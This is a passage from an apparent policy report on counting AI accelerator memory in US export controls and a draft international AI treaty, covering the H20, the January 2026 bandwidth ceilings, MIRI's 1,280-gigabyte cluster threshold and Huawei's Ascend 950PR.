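The same rule did measure DRAM by storage when it defined which memory factories count as advanced. The old definition relied on the half-pitch, a measure of how finely a factory can print its circuits. Manufacturers had found that they could store much more data per square millimetre without printing any finer, by using more compact memory cells or stacking dies. So the Bureau replaced the half-pitch with limits on memory cell size and on storage per square millimetre. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) amended the December rule six weeks later. Treaty drafters would be wise to limit what memory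 can do rather than how factories make it, since manufacturing methods change fastest.

### HBM in a finished package

The HBM control does not cover memory mounted beside a processor in a package whose dominant function is processing. The Bureau of Industry and Security reasoned that the controls on finished chips were enough for such packages. But those controls depended on processing performance, so a package with several HBM stacks and a very weak processor would have a low TPP and could fall below the thresholds.

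AI Frontiers reported that several Taiwanese companies made use of this in late 2024 and early 2025 by attaching Samsung HBM loosely to very simple processors. The products appeared to comply with the rules, but the buyer in China could remove the memory afterwards. The research firm SemiAnalysis judged that this trade had ended, because the companies' revenues had returned to normal. This evidence is indirect and would not reveal new sellers doing the same thing on a smaller scale.

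The exclusion may never have covered such products, because memory is arguably the dominant function of a package whose processor does almost nothing. But someone has to make that judgement for each product, which is hard for a customs officer with only a sealed package and a data sheet. AI Frontiers proposes that the Bureau warn chip makers and packaging companies to look out for orders in which the HBM would be easy to remove.

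The same exclusion would do more damage in a treaty that capped total HBM, because a party could reduce its declared stock by mounting stacks on processors. The simplest remedy would be to count each stack from the day it leaves the factory until someone destroys it, whatever it is attached to.

### The H20 and the April 2025 licence requirement

The December 2024 rule covered memory sold separately from chips, but the thresholds for finished chips still depended on arithmetic performance. NVIDIA had designed the H20 for the Chinese market to stay below those thresholds. The H20 performs 148 TFLOP/s at 16 bits, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, just under the 2,400 at which one of the thresholds in force began.

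NVIDIA had cut the H20's arithmetic speed to about a seventh of the H100's, but had not cut its memory. The table compares the two chips and shows the results of the DeepSeek V4 Pro calculations for each. The decode and prefill rows assume sixteen chips. The pre-training row assumes 10,000 chips, with the H20 and H100 reaching the same share of their peak speed.

| Measure | H100 | H20 | H20 relative to H100 |
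|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic throughput, 16-bit | 989 TFLOP/s | 148 TFLOP/s | 15% |
| TPP | 15,800 | 2,368 | 15% |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 4.0 TB/s | 119% |
| Memory capacity | 80 GB | 96 GB | 120% |
| V4 Pro decode, 64 users | 6,700 tokens/s | 8,000 tokens/s | 119% |
| V4 Pro decode, 1,000 users | 67,000 tokens/s | 48,000 tokens/s | 72% |
| V4 Pro prefill | 323,000 tokens/s | 48,000 tokens/s | 15% |
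| V4 Pro pre-training | 20 days | About 130 days | 6.7 times as long |

An H20 counts as 0.15 H100-equivalents but 1.19 H100-bandwidth-equivalents. It is the better chip for serving small batches of users, but it loses this advantage in larger batches because sixteen H20s reach their arithmetic limit on V4 Pro at about 600 users, compared with 4,800 for sixteen H100s. The arithmetic thresholds had kept a chip suited to pre-training out of China but had barely restricted one suited to answering users or generating the long answers that reinforcement learning depends on.

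NVIDIA disclosed in a filing to investors that US officials told it on 9 April 2025 that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth (the speed of its links to other chips) or a combination of the two. The filing gives no numbers. Press reports put the memory bandwidth threshold at 1,400 GB/s, a figure that appears in bills before Congress. Under the filing's wording, the threshold would be the H20's own bandwidth of 4.0 TB/s, nearly three times as high.

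Officials said the requirement addressed the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The United States had restricted sales of chips for use in such machines since 2022. Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* reported IFP's argument that Chinese companies were probably already building them. IFP wrote that Tencent had installed H20s in a facility for training a large model, very likely in breach of the existing rules. A supercomputer needs fast links as well as fast memory, which may be why the requirement covered both.

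The restriction lasted about three months. Fortune (2025) reported that the Trump administration reversed course in July, as part of a trade truce with China, and signalled that it might allow H20 sales again. A government that imposes a memory limit by notice can remove it the same way. A treaty limit would be harder to drop, and for the same reason harder to correct if the drafters chose the wrong number.

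### The January 2026 ceilings

In December 2025, President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of a much stronger chip, NVIDIA's H200, in exchange for a 25% fee, according to the legal publisher JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the policy into effect on 15 January. It replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s.

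A chip has to meet both conditions. Tom's Hardware gives the H200 a TPP of 15,832 and 4.8 TB/s of memory bandwidth, about three-quarters of each ceiling. AMD's MI325X, the other chip that the rule names, has a TPP of 20,800 and 6 TB/s, just under both ceilings. Officials seem to have set the ceilings to fit these two products. Nine months earlier, the government had stopped sales of the H20, which has less memory bandwidth than the H200 and less than a sixth of its arithmetic throughput.

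The memory ceiling is a second test that applies only to chips that already need a licence because of their arithmetic performance. A chip with a very low TPP and 8,000 GB/s of memory bandwidth would not need a licence under the arithmetic thresholds, so the January test would not apply to it. The H20 also came onto the market without needing a licence under the arithmetic thresholds. Only a separate bandwidth threshold, like the one in the April 2025 notice, covers such chips.

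The definition of total DRAM bandwidth is the most carefully drafted part of the three rules. It adds up all the bandwidth between the chip and its DRAM, whether the memory is HBM in the same package or GDDR outside it. This avoids a problem with the December 2024 control, which designers can escape by using a slower type of memory.

A chip can also read another chip's memory through the links between them. Under the rule, a company must count any of this traffic that it leaves out of its interconnect bandwidth as DRAM bandwidth, so no connection to DRAM can be left out of both totals. But the definition covers only DRAM, so it would exclude SRAM and high-bandwidth flash.

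Capacity has no ceiling, although an applicant must report how much DRAM the chip's package contains and a laboratory must confirm the figure. The H200 has 141 GB and the MI325X has 256 GB. Three of the largest HBM4 stacks, at about 2 TB/s and 64 GB each, would hold 192 GB and stay under the bandwidth ceiling, but a fourth would exceed it. If memory makers later doubled the capacity of each stack without changing its bandwidth, a chip could carry 384 GB under the same ceiling.

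The reported capacity also leaves out memory outside the package, even though the bandwidth figure includes it. A drafter who wanted to cap memory capacity could not copy this definition unchanged.

### Testing chips and counting sales

Under the January rule, an independent laboratory in the United States must review every shipment before it leaves the country. The Bureau of Industry and Security lets the laboratory test a sample of its own choosing from each batch. The laboratory confirms the chip's TPP, total DRAM bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and the memory capacity in the package. It must have no financial stake in the sale and no Chinese owner. The applicant must also explain any change to the chip's specifications since its launch, which makes it harder to sell a faster version under an old name.

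The rule's limit on total sales is the closest it comes to a real cap. For each type of chip, a company's exports to China and Macau cannot exceed 50% of what it has shipped to customers in the United States since the chip's launch, measured in TPP. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, estimates this limit at nearly 900,000 H200-equivalents, roughly twice the output it projects for Chinese factories in 2026.

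Nobody totals the memory of the chips China is allowed to buy. If China used its whole allowance to buy 900,000 H200s, it would gain the arithmetic capacity of about 900,000 H100s, the memory bandwidth of about 1.3 million H100s, and about 127 petabytes of memory. The choice of unit makes no difference when all the chips are the same type, because every H200 has the same TPP and the same memory. It would matter in a treaty with a single total for all chips, because a party could then fill its allowance with whichever chip had the most memory for its TPP.

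The 50% limit also grows with the American market, because a company can sell one more chip to China for every two more it sells in the United States. A treaty could use a similar ratio, but it would keep one party's purchases in proportion to the other's without limiting the total amount of hardware they hold.

The rule also requires exporters to certify that sales to China will not delay any order from an American customer. In a letter to the Commerce Department, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026) raised the concern that the global DRAM shortage might make this requirement impossible to meet. If so, the shortage could hold back sales of chips that pass both performance tests.

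### Bandwidth thresholds in Congress

Several bills would write a standalone bandwidth threshold into law, which the January rule lacks. The GAIN AI Act would require chip makers to offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China and certain other countries. In the October 2025 text published by the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), a chip counts as advanced if it passes one of several arithmetic thresholds or if its total DRAM bandwidth is at least 1,400 GB/s. Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* notes that the thresholds would cover the H20.

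The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress review individual sales. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced it in December 2025, after the H200 decision. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025) reported that Congress would have to receive notice of any sale to adversaries involving a processor at least as capable as the H20, and would have 30 days to respond. Tom's Hardware reported that the committee later advanced the bill.

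The Senate text, available from the U.S. Congress, covers a chip that reaches any one of three bandwidth figures:

- 1,400 GB/s of total DRAM bandwidth
- 1,100 GB/s of interconnect bandwidth
- 1,700 GB/s for the two together

The combined limit stops a chip from passing by staying just below each of the other two. A chip with 1,300 GB/s to its memory and 1,000 GB/s to other chips would pass both separate limits, but its total of 2,300 GB/s would be well over the combined limit. For comparison, 1,400 GB/s is slightly more than the bandwidth of two of the H100's five HBM stacks, or of 27 DDR5 server modules. The bill would also let the Commerce Department update the numbers, starting two years after the department submits an AI strategy to Congress.

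As of July 2026, these thresholds were not yet in statute. The GAIN AI Act passed the Senate in 2025, and the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) says the January rule took up its core principles. It also presents the AI Overwatch Act as a way to put the rule's controls into statute. The office's news item *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (15 July 2026) reported that the AI Overwatch Act and two other chip bills were due to go into the Senate's annual defence bill, but warned that much about the defence bill remained unsettled.

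### From a sales threshold to a treaty cap

All of these thresholds apply to individual stacks or chips, regardless of how many a buyer acquires. Like a ceiling per chip, they therefore let a buyer make up for slow chips with more of them. The 10,000 H100s in the earlier examples have a total memory bandwidth of 33,500 TB/s. About 24,000 chips with just under 1,400 GB/s each would have the same total, and none of them would reach the threshold in the Senate bill.

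A cap limits the total across all chips, so the choice of unit matters more than it does in a screening rule. The US exception for small shipments has a yearly allowance of 26.9 million TPP. A treaty that used the same number would permit about 1,700 H100s, with 5,700 TB/s of total memory bandwidth, or about 11,400 H20s, with 45,000 TB/s. The two fleets would count as equal, though the H20s would have eight times the memory bandwidth.

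Treaty drafters could reuse much of the US texts, applying them to a total across chips instead of to each chip. The January rule's definition of total DRAM bandwidth would need almost no change to be used in that sum. An independent laboratory could test samples to establish the bandwidth of each type of chip, and inspectors would then only need to count chips. However, the January rule requires American laboratories, and neither party would accept laboratories that answered only to the other.

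The accounting in the HBM exception would be useful for stacks that are not yet in a chip. A treaty inspector could compare the number of stacks that entered a packaging factory with the number that came out in finished chips. The 1% tolerance would need rethinking, because packaging may well destroy more than 1% of the stacks. The factory would have to keep the broken parts for inspection.

Drafters would also have to add a cap on each party's total, which no export rule contains. Export rules apply when a chip or a stack crosses a border or changes hands, so they don't cover the chips that American companies use at home, the memory that China makes for itself, or whatever Chinese buyers had stockpiled before the December 2024 control took effect. The cap would have to include all three.

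## A draft treaty with a 1,280-gigabyte memory limit

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI, has drafted a treaty that would cover the chips a country makes and uses at home. Its Technical Governance Team published the text in November 2025, and MIRI added a memory limit in April 2026. No government has adopted the treaty.

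The draft treaty would require the owner of any cluster of chips with more than 1,280 GB of memory, the amount in 16 H100s, to register the cluster and let inspectors in. It would not cap how much memory a country could own.

### What a party would have to register

The draft limits training runs by their total operations. Training a new model could use at most 10²⁴ operations, about a tenth of what DeepSeek's V4 Pro took to pre-train, and further training of an existing model could use at most 10²³. Any run above 10²² would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors before it began.

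Inspectors can enforce these ceilings only if they know where the chips are. Article V would give each party 120 days to move every "covered chip cluster" into declared facilities and submit a register of chip types, quantities and serial numbers. The party would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction.

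In November 2025, Article II's definition of a cluster covered any set of chips with more arithmetic throughput than 16 H100s. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (MIRI, 2026) widened it to "aggregate effective computing capacity or accelerator memory greater than 16 H100-equivalents", so exceeding either limit would be enough. Chips would belong to the same cluster if they were in one place, if the links between their servers had a combined bandwidth above 25 gigabits per second, or if they worked together over any network.

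Few homes or offices have an internet connection as fast as 25 gigabits per second, so ordinary people would not form a cluster by accident. That speed, about 3 GB/s, is still very slow for AI hardware. It is roughly a hundredth of the link speed that DeepSeek's rule of thumb gives for a single H100.

The team picked 16 H100s as a compromise, because a higher threshold would let hidden clusters do more training and a lower one would be harder to enforce. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hobbyists rarely own that many. The team expects inspectors to find a site with 100,000 chips easily but thinks clusters of fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find.

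In an online discussion of the draft, one critic called the threshold too low. He calculated that 16 H100s would need almost 2,000 years to match the largest training runs of the time, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and suggested 64 chips instead. The team replied that its ceiling was 10²⁴ operations, 500 times lower, and that an H100 works twice as fast at 8-bit precision as he had assumed. The critic also said that such a small cluster wouldn't have enough memory for a frontier training run. That is true of 16 H100s, but the original definition did not guarantee it for other chips.

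### Why arithmetic came first

The draft treaty's notes describe high-bandwidth memory as important in training, but less important than the number of operations a chip performs each second. For that reason, the treaty uses the H100-equivalent as its main unit.

The best argument for this ranking starts from what the draft prohibits. If the prohibited act is a training run above a certain number of operations, arithmetic throughput tells an inspector how long a hidden cluster would need to commit it:

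time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved)

Sixteen H100s at 8-bit precision and half their peak speed would reach 10²² operations in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ in two years. An inspector who knew only that the cluster had 1,280 GB of memory could work out which models would fit on it, but not how soon it could finish training one.

In the V4 Pro calculations, too, pre-training slowed when the chips' arithmetic speed fell but not when their bandwidth fell. A government worried mainly about pre-training would therefore learn more from counting operations per second than gigabytes of memory.

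The argument is weaker for reinforcement learning, because generating a model's attempts takes a lot of time but few operations. V4 Pro needs about 390 billion operations to write a token and then train on it, so the draft's ceiling of 10²³ operations for further training would allow about 250 billion tokens, or about 16 million attempts of 16,000 tokens each. A party could therefore stay under the ceiling and still do a great deal of reinforcement learning, in which memory bandwidth is often the limit.

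The paper acknowledges part of this problem. It says that AI development may be moving towards models that gain ability by doing more computation when they answer, and that restricting the use of finished models would require more intrusive controls than the draft contains. It considers arithmetic sufficient if governments adopt the agreement soon.

### The gap that distributed training opened

MIRI added the memory limit because of distributed training, in which many separate sites train one model together.

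Large training runs already use several copies of a model, as in the V4 Pro example, and combine their updates after each step. Developers have normally done this over very fast links inside one data centre, though *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes that some have trained models, including GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5, across several data centres.

Newer methods need much less communication. Each site trains its copy alone for many steps and then sends only the total change. *DiLoCoX* (2025), which describes one such method, writes the change as

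δᵢ = θ(start) − θᵢ(end)

where θ(start) is the set of parameters that all sites shared at the beginning of the round and θᵢ(end) is what site i has after training on its own. The sites average their changes and begin the next round from the result. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale*, the latest versions, combined with 4-bit compression, reduce the demand on links about 100-fold compared with synchronising in the ordinary way.

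The November draft already prohibited unregistered training of this kind, since chips that work together over a network count as one cluster. MIRI was concerned about enforcement, because someone could secretly collect thousands of chips at sites that were each below the registration threshold. If inspectors found one site, the owner could deny that it was part of anything larger. The two years that 16 H100s would need to reach the ceiling would not offer much protection if enough sites worked in parallel.

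Memory matters here because, in the simpler methods, every site has to hold the whole model. *DiLoCoX* reports that OpenDiLoCo, an earlier system, needed enough accelerator memory for all the parameters and the training software's record of recent changes. At the 8 bytes per parameter assumed earlier for V4 Pro, 1,280 GB would hold 160 billion parameters, leaving no room for intermediate results. V4 Pro would need ten times that much memory, and the older DeepSeek V3.2 about four times.

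The original definition did not enforce this restriction, because it limited arithmetic and some chips have a lot of memory relative to their arithmetic performance. A site could have held 107 of NVIDIA's H20s without exceeding 16 H100-equivalents. Together they have more than 10,000 GB of memory, enough for about 1.3 trillion parameters on the same assumption. The new limit allows 13 H20s, which could hold about 156 billion parameters.

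MIRI estimates that the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and requires five times as many sites. More sites mean more purchases to disguise and more technicians who might report the project. MIRI expects this to make the draft's other measures, including whistleblower rewards and short-notice inspections, more effective.

These figures come from a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to scales nobody has tried. They also depend on which chips the evader has. The largest unregistered site shrinks eightfold for H20s but stays the same for H100s, so an evader who had hidden only H100s would need as many sites as before. The fivefold figure presumably describes an evader who chooses chips with plenty of memory.

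The memory limit is also less effective if the sites divide the model among themselves. Epoch AI notes that no site then has to hold the whole model, so machines with little memory can take part. *DiLoCoX* describes training a model of more than 100 billion parameters this way. Dividing the model adds traffic between the sites, because its parts have to exchange intermediate results during training.

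MIRI does not claim that a memory limit solves the problem. MIRI researcher Robi Rahman wrote the paper behind the amendment. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of his findings says that hardware in small, unregistered sites could carry out a training run of 10²⁶ operations for less than $4 billion, which it calls unappealing but not prohibitive. At $500,000 for 16 H100s per site, that money would buy up to 8,000 sites, all of which the owner would have to keep secret. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) recommends thresholds for both memory and arithmetic, along with chip tracking, whistleblowing and forensic accounting.

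### The same limit on different chips

Huawei's Ascend 950DT has 144 GB of memory and about half the arithmetic throughput of an H100. A cluster needs 32 of them to exceed the draft's arithmetic limit but only nine, which hold 1,296 GB, to exceed the memory limit. The table gives the same calculation for other chips. Its last column shows the arithmetic throughput of the largest cluster that an owner could keep unregistered under both limits.

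| Chip | Memory | Chips that exceed the arithmetic limit | Chips that exceed the memory limit | Largest unregistered cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | 80 GB | 17 | 17 | 16 H100-equivalents |
| NVIDIA H200 | 141 GB | 17 | 10 | 9 |
| AMD MI325X | 256 GB | 13 | 6 | 6.6 |
| NVIDIA B300 | 288 GB | 5 to 8 | 5 | About 9 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 144 GB | 32 | 9 | 4 |
| NVIDIA H20 | 96 GB | 108 | 14 | 1.9 |

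The B300 has a range because its score depends on the number format. At 16 bits it does about 2,250 TFLOP/s, so seven nearly equal 16 H100s. NVIDIA gave the chip extra speed at 4 bits, roughly 15,000 TFLOP/s, which makes its TPP about 60,000, and by that measure five chips exceed the limit. The draft states the limit as both 15,840 TFLOP/s and a TPP of 253,440. These are equivalent for the H100 but not for the B300, so an annex would have to specify which format counts.

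On the 4-bit measure, both limits apply to the B300 at five chips, so adding the memory limit changes nothing. For the 950DT and the H20, memory is by far the tighter limit. Chinese operators are likely to have these two chips, because Huawei makes the 950DT and NVIDIA designed the H20 for the Chinese market.

A Chinese university could keep eight 950DTs without registering them, which would give it a quarter of the arithmetic capacity that an American university could have in unregistered H100s. China's negotiators might reasonably call this unequal. American negotiators could reply, also correctly, that eight 950DTs hold 1,152 GB, so the two clusters could hold models of nearly the same size, which is what the memory limit is meant to control.

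The inequality would matter less than under a national cap, because a registered cluster could continue doing permitted work. The burden of registration would fall mainly on universities and small companies that would otherwise have had no contact with inspectors.

A limit fixed in gigabytes would also allow fewer chips as memory per chip grows. Five MI325Xs have exactly 1,280 GB, so adding a sixth would make the cluster subject to the rules. If each chip had 512 GB, the limit would allow only two. The draft would let a technical body revise such numbers, subject to a veto by the United States or China.

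### Which memory, and whether bandwidth should count

MIRI's definition refers to "accelerator memory", but its explanation of the change refers to high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A limit on HBM alone would miss some hardware, such as an AI chip without HBM that Huawei already sells. "Accelerator memory" would presumably include that chip's memory, but the draft does not define the term.

Memory that several processors share is harder to classify. Apple has sold a desktop computer, the Mac Studio, with up to 512 GB of memory shared by its main processor and graphics cores. The draft's definition of AI chips may include hardware that was not built for AI but can do the work. Three such computers would have 1,536 GB, so under a broad reading of "accelerator memory" their owner could have to register them, even though they cost a small fraction of $500,000. A narrow reading would exclude the ordinary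 DRAM in a server, where software can keep part of a model's data, although the model then runs more slowly.

Drafters could count all the DRAM that a chip can reach, as the US rule of January 2026 does for bandwidth, if they added an exception for personal computers and decided how to treat SRAM and flash.

The definition of a cluster does not include bandwidth. Adding it would make little difference for the chips in use today. Sixteen H100s have 53.6 TB/s of bandwidth, and a limit set at that total would apply at 14 H20s, 12 H200s or 14 Ascend 950DTs. The capacity limit already applies at 14 H20s, 10 H200s or 9 Ascend 950DTs, because these chips have at least as many gigabytes for each terabyte per second as the H100. A bandwidth limit would matter for chips with very fast but very small memories, such as those that keep the model in SRAM.

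The draft would also allow the technical body to restrict the arithmetic speed or the memory bandwidth of registered chips so that they could run finished models but not train new ones. The calculations for V4 Pro suggest that only the arithmetic restriction would work, because a bandwidth restriction slows decode but not pre-training.

### Proposals that count only operations

MIRI's text circulates in two versions. The version of *Article II* on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, still had the arithmetic-only definition in June 2026. According to a note there, 16 H100s is twice the size the book describes as clearly safe, but is probably safe for some time yet.

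Most other proposals also leave memory out of their thresholds. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the enforcement measures in eight proposals, including MIRI's. Two would restrict chips' arithmetic speed or number formats and five would restrict bandwidth or latency, but the comparison has no category for limits on memory capacity. The paper mentions the three makers of HBM only as a convenient place to monitor chip production.

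Koopmanschap and Barten use FLOP or FLOP/s because they think a threshold should mark the amount of computing above which a violation becomes possible. When the violation is a large training run, arithmetic is the natural measure. They mention TPP as an alternative, and their method would accept any equivalent metric. Their argument doesn't rule out gigabytes, but they don't consider that two clusters with the same arithmetic capacity could train models of very different sizes, which is the case MIRI's amendment addresses.

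They divide enforcement into monitoring known sites, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. Their main finding, which still bears on the amendment, is that the search for hidden chips fails as the threshold falls. Satellites reliably detect sites above about 10 megawatts, or some 10,000 H100-equivalents, and may miss smaller ones. At the same ratio, 16 H100s would draw about 16 kilowatts. MIRI's memory limit would require the owner of 14 H20s to register them, though together they can do only as much arithmetic as two H100s.

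Inspectors would have to find clusters that small through sales records, informants and interviews. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's attempt to trace 20.2 million AI chips, which matched 15.7 million to the companies that own them and 1.1 million only to China as a whole. The remaining 3.4 million belonged to a mixture of small companies and unknown owners. The memory limit closes a gap in the treaty's text but adds to the number of small clusters that inspectors would have to find. Most of the added clusters would consist of chips with a lot of memory and little computing power, such as the H20.

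## Huawei's Ascend 950PR: an AI chip without HBM

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, began selling the Ascend 950PR in early 2026. Its memory seems more similar to the DRAM in phones than to HBM, so a treaty that capped only HBM might not cover the chip. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 750,000 of these chips in 2026, about half of its AI chips for the year.

### One processor, two memories

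Huawei also uses the 950PR's processor die in a second chip, the 950DT, which has faster memory. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, announced both chips in a September 2025 speech, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025). He presented the 950PR as a chip for prefill and for the recommendation systems of shopping and video apps, and the 950DT as a chip for decode and training.

| | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT |
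|---|---|---|
| Intended work | Prefill, recommendation | Decode, training |
| Planned release | Early 2026 | Late 2026 |
| Arithmetic throughput, 8-bit | 1,000 TFLOP/s | 1,000 TFLOP/s |
| Huawei's name for the memory | HiBL 1.0 | HiZQ 2.0 |
| Memory capacity | 128 GB | 144 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.6 TB/s | 4.0 TB/s |
| Machine balance | 625 operations per byte | 250 operations per byte |

Xu gave no memory figures for the 950PR in the speech. The 128 GB and 1.6 TB/s figures come from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reveals long-range Ascend chip roadmap* (2025), which covered the same event.

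The first product with the chip, a card called the Atlas 350, falls short of these numbers. Tom's Hardware lists it with 112 GB of memory and about 1,560 TFLOP/s at 4-bit precision, where Huawei had promised 2,000. *Китай смеется над санкциями США* (2026), from the Russian news site CNews, puts its memory bandwidth at 1.4 TB/s. Both memory figures are exactly seven-eighths of the announced ones, as they would be if the card used only seven of eight equal memory modules.

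### What kind of memory it is

Huawei says that the 950PR has HBM. Xu called HiBL 1.0 a "low-cost HBM" of Huawei's own design, cheaper for its purpose than the HBM3E and HBM4E that Korean and American companies make. The trade press has mostly called it HBM too. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* still described the Atlas 350 as carrying HBM, but noted that Huawei doesn't say who makes the memory. TrendForce, a market research firm, adds that Huawei hasn't disclosed how it is made either.

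Epoch AI thinks the 950PR probably doesn't use HBM. Huawei was mass-producing the chip in the first quarter of 2026, when CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, was making plenty of LPDDR but too little HBM for hundreds of thousands of chips. A purported photograph of the 950PR also shows what appear to be memory modules too far from the processor dies to be HBM. The chip has the same memory capacity as Huawei's previous model, the 910C, but only half the bandwidth.

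This evidence is inconclusive because nobody has published a teardown that identifies the memory, and the photograph may not be genuine. Epoch AI says CXMT may have built a custom part for Huawei, somewhere between LPDDR and HBM, but elsewhere in the same analysis it calls the memory LPDDR.

A treaty could settle whether HiBL counts as HBM by measuring its bandwidth per unit area. The US rule of December 2024 sets its threshold for HBM at 2 GB/s per square millimetre. The 950PR's 1,600 GB/s would fall below that threshold if its memory covered more than 800 mm², roughly the area of seven HBM stacks. Without such a test, China could declare that HiBL is not HBM, even though Huawei has advertised it as HBM.

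### How ordinary DRAM reaches 1.6 TB/s

LPDDR can reach a high total bandwidth if a designer uses enough of it. Patel and Singh put the memory bandwidth of a current flagship phone at about 77 GB/s, so 1.6 TB/s equals the combined bandwidth of about 21 phones.

Designers can't keep adding LPDDR to raise bandwidth, because the processor's edge has room for only so many data wires. CXMT advertises LPDDR5X that transfers 10,667 million bits a second over each data wire, or 1.33 GB/s. At that rate, a chip would need 1,200 data wires to reach 1.6 TB/s and 3,000 to reach the 4 TB/s of the 950DT. HBM connects that many wires through an interposer. LPDDR comes in packages with far fewer wires, which designers can place further from the processor and connect with cheaper wiring, but the processor's edge then fills up with connections at a much lower total bandwidth.

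### What the lower bandwidth costs

The table repeats the earlier calculations for DeepSeek's V4 Pro with sixteen chips of each kind, under the same assumptions, to show where the missing bandwidth matters.

| Work on V4 Pro | Sixteen 950PRs | Sixteen 950DTs |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 163,000 tokens/s | 163,000 tokens/s |
| Decode, 1 user | 730 tokens/s | 1,830 tokens/s |
| Decode, 64 users | 3,200 tokens/s | 8,000 tokens/s |
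| Decode, 1,000 users | 32,000 tokens/s | 80,000 tokens/s |

The two chips are equally fast in prefill because they have the same processor and arithmetic speed is the limit. The 950PR needs about 5,100 prompt tokens per step to reach that limit, compared with 2,000 for the 950DT. In decode, the 950DT is 2.5 times as fast in every row because it has 2.5 times the bandwidth.

The 950PR has roughly half the arithmetic throughput and memory bandwidth of an H100. It therefore isn't especially short of bandwidth for its arithmetic, with a machine balance of 625 operations per byte at 8 bits, close to the H100's 590.

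These are ceilings, and there appear to be no independent measurements of how close the 950PR comes to them. Huawei claims that the Atlas 350 is 2.87 times as fast as NVIDIA's H20 at 4-bit precision, but Tom's Hardware points out that the claim can't be verified, since the H20 has no native support for that format. BestHub's *DeepSeek‑V4 Inference Cost Showdown* presents a "real-world benchmark" in which a 950PR reads 35,700 prompt tokens a second and an H100 reads 70,700. Those two figures and its figure for the 910C all come to about 36 tokens a second per advertised TFLOP/s. Measurements of different chips running different software would be unlikely to agree so closely, so somebody probably calculated the figures from the data sheets.

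Measurements on other chips support the general point about decode. *A-IO* (2026) profiled an older Huawei chip, the Ascend 910B, as it wrote 512 tokens with a 7-billion-parameter model. The chip read about 7.1 TB from its HBM, almost exactly the amount needed to read the 14 GB model 512 times. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) reports 271 tokens a second for a single user on a server of H20s with 141 GB of memory each. The comparable figure for NVIDIA's B300 is 384, only 1.4 times as high, although a B300 has about fifteen times the 16-bit arithmetic throughput of a standard H20. Both speeds depend on extensive software tuning, including a method that guesses several tokens ahead, so their ratio doesn't isolate the effect of memory.

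### Splitting a service between two kinds of chip

An operator who owns both chips can use each for the stage that suits it. A 950PR processes the prompt and builds the KV cache, then sends the cache over the network to a 950DT, which generates the answer. Engineers call this disaggregation and already do it on Huawei hardware with identical chips. *FlashOffloading* (2026) tested a cluster of 910Cs in which 32 dies processed prompts and another 32 generated answers.

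Huawei mainly saves on HBM. Suppose a user sends a prompt of 10,000 tokens and gets an answer of 1,000, on a service with 1,000 users. At the speeds in the table, a group of sixteen 950DTs would spend 61 milliseconds on the prompt and 12.5 on the answer. If 950PRs processed the prompts instead, the same 950DTs could serve nearly six times as many requests. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens and an answer of 10,000, they could serve only 5% more, because they would spend nearly all their time on decode either way.

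Epoch AI's estimates for 2026 imply about 2.3 950PRs for each 950DT. On V4 Pro, that mix would keep both chips busy if the service read about five tokens for every one it wrote. AI agents can read more than five tokens for each one they write. *MemExplorer* (2026), which searches for good chip designs by simulation, uses an agent task with 90,000 tokens of input and 8,000 of output, about eleven to one.

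Sending the cache takes little time if the links are fast. With the standard cache of 250 KB per token, a 10,000-token prompt produces 2.5 GB. Huawei advertises 2 TB/s of interconnect bandwidth for the 950, which Epoch AI takes to mean about 1 TB/s in each direction, so the transfer would take at least 2.5 milliseconds. Slower links may also be enough. *Prefill/Decode-Aware Evaluation of LLM Inference on Emerging AI Accelerators* (2026) modelled a service that processed prompts on NVIDIA's A100 and generated answers on hardware from the American company Groq. It found the split worthwhile for most practical workloads even over a 25-gigabit Ethernet link.

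*When Does Disaggregation Pay?* (2026) simulated eight models on many chip designs with the same total power budget. Separating prefill from decode raised throughput for seven of the models but lowered it by 5% for V4 Pro. A finer split, which also gave the attention and feed-forward parts of decode to different chips, raised throughput for all eight. The simulation showed no benefit when prompts were short relative to answers. But the paper compared designs by throughput for a given amount of power, and an operator short of HBM might accept slightly lower throughput to use less of it.

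Operators can already separate the stages using identical chips, so *MemExplorer* concludes that the gain comes from giving each stage the memory technology that suits it. This supports Huawei's approach, and a cap on HBM would give every party a reason to copy it.

According to Chow and Chen's *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China's AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model*, DeepSeek expected its V4 service to have limited throughput until large 950PR systems shipped in quantity in the second half of 2026.

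### What each cap would record

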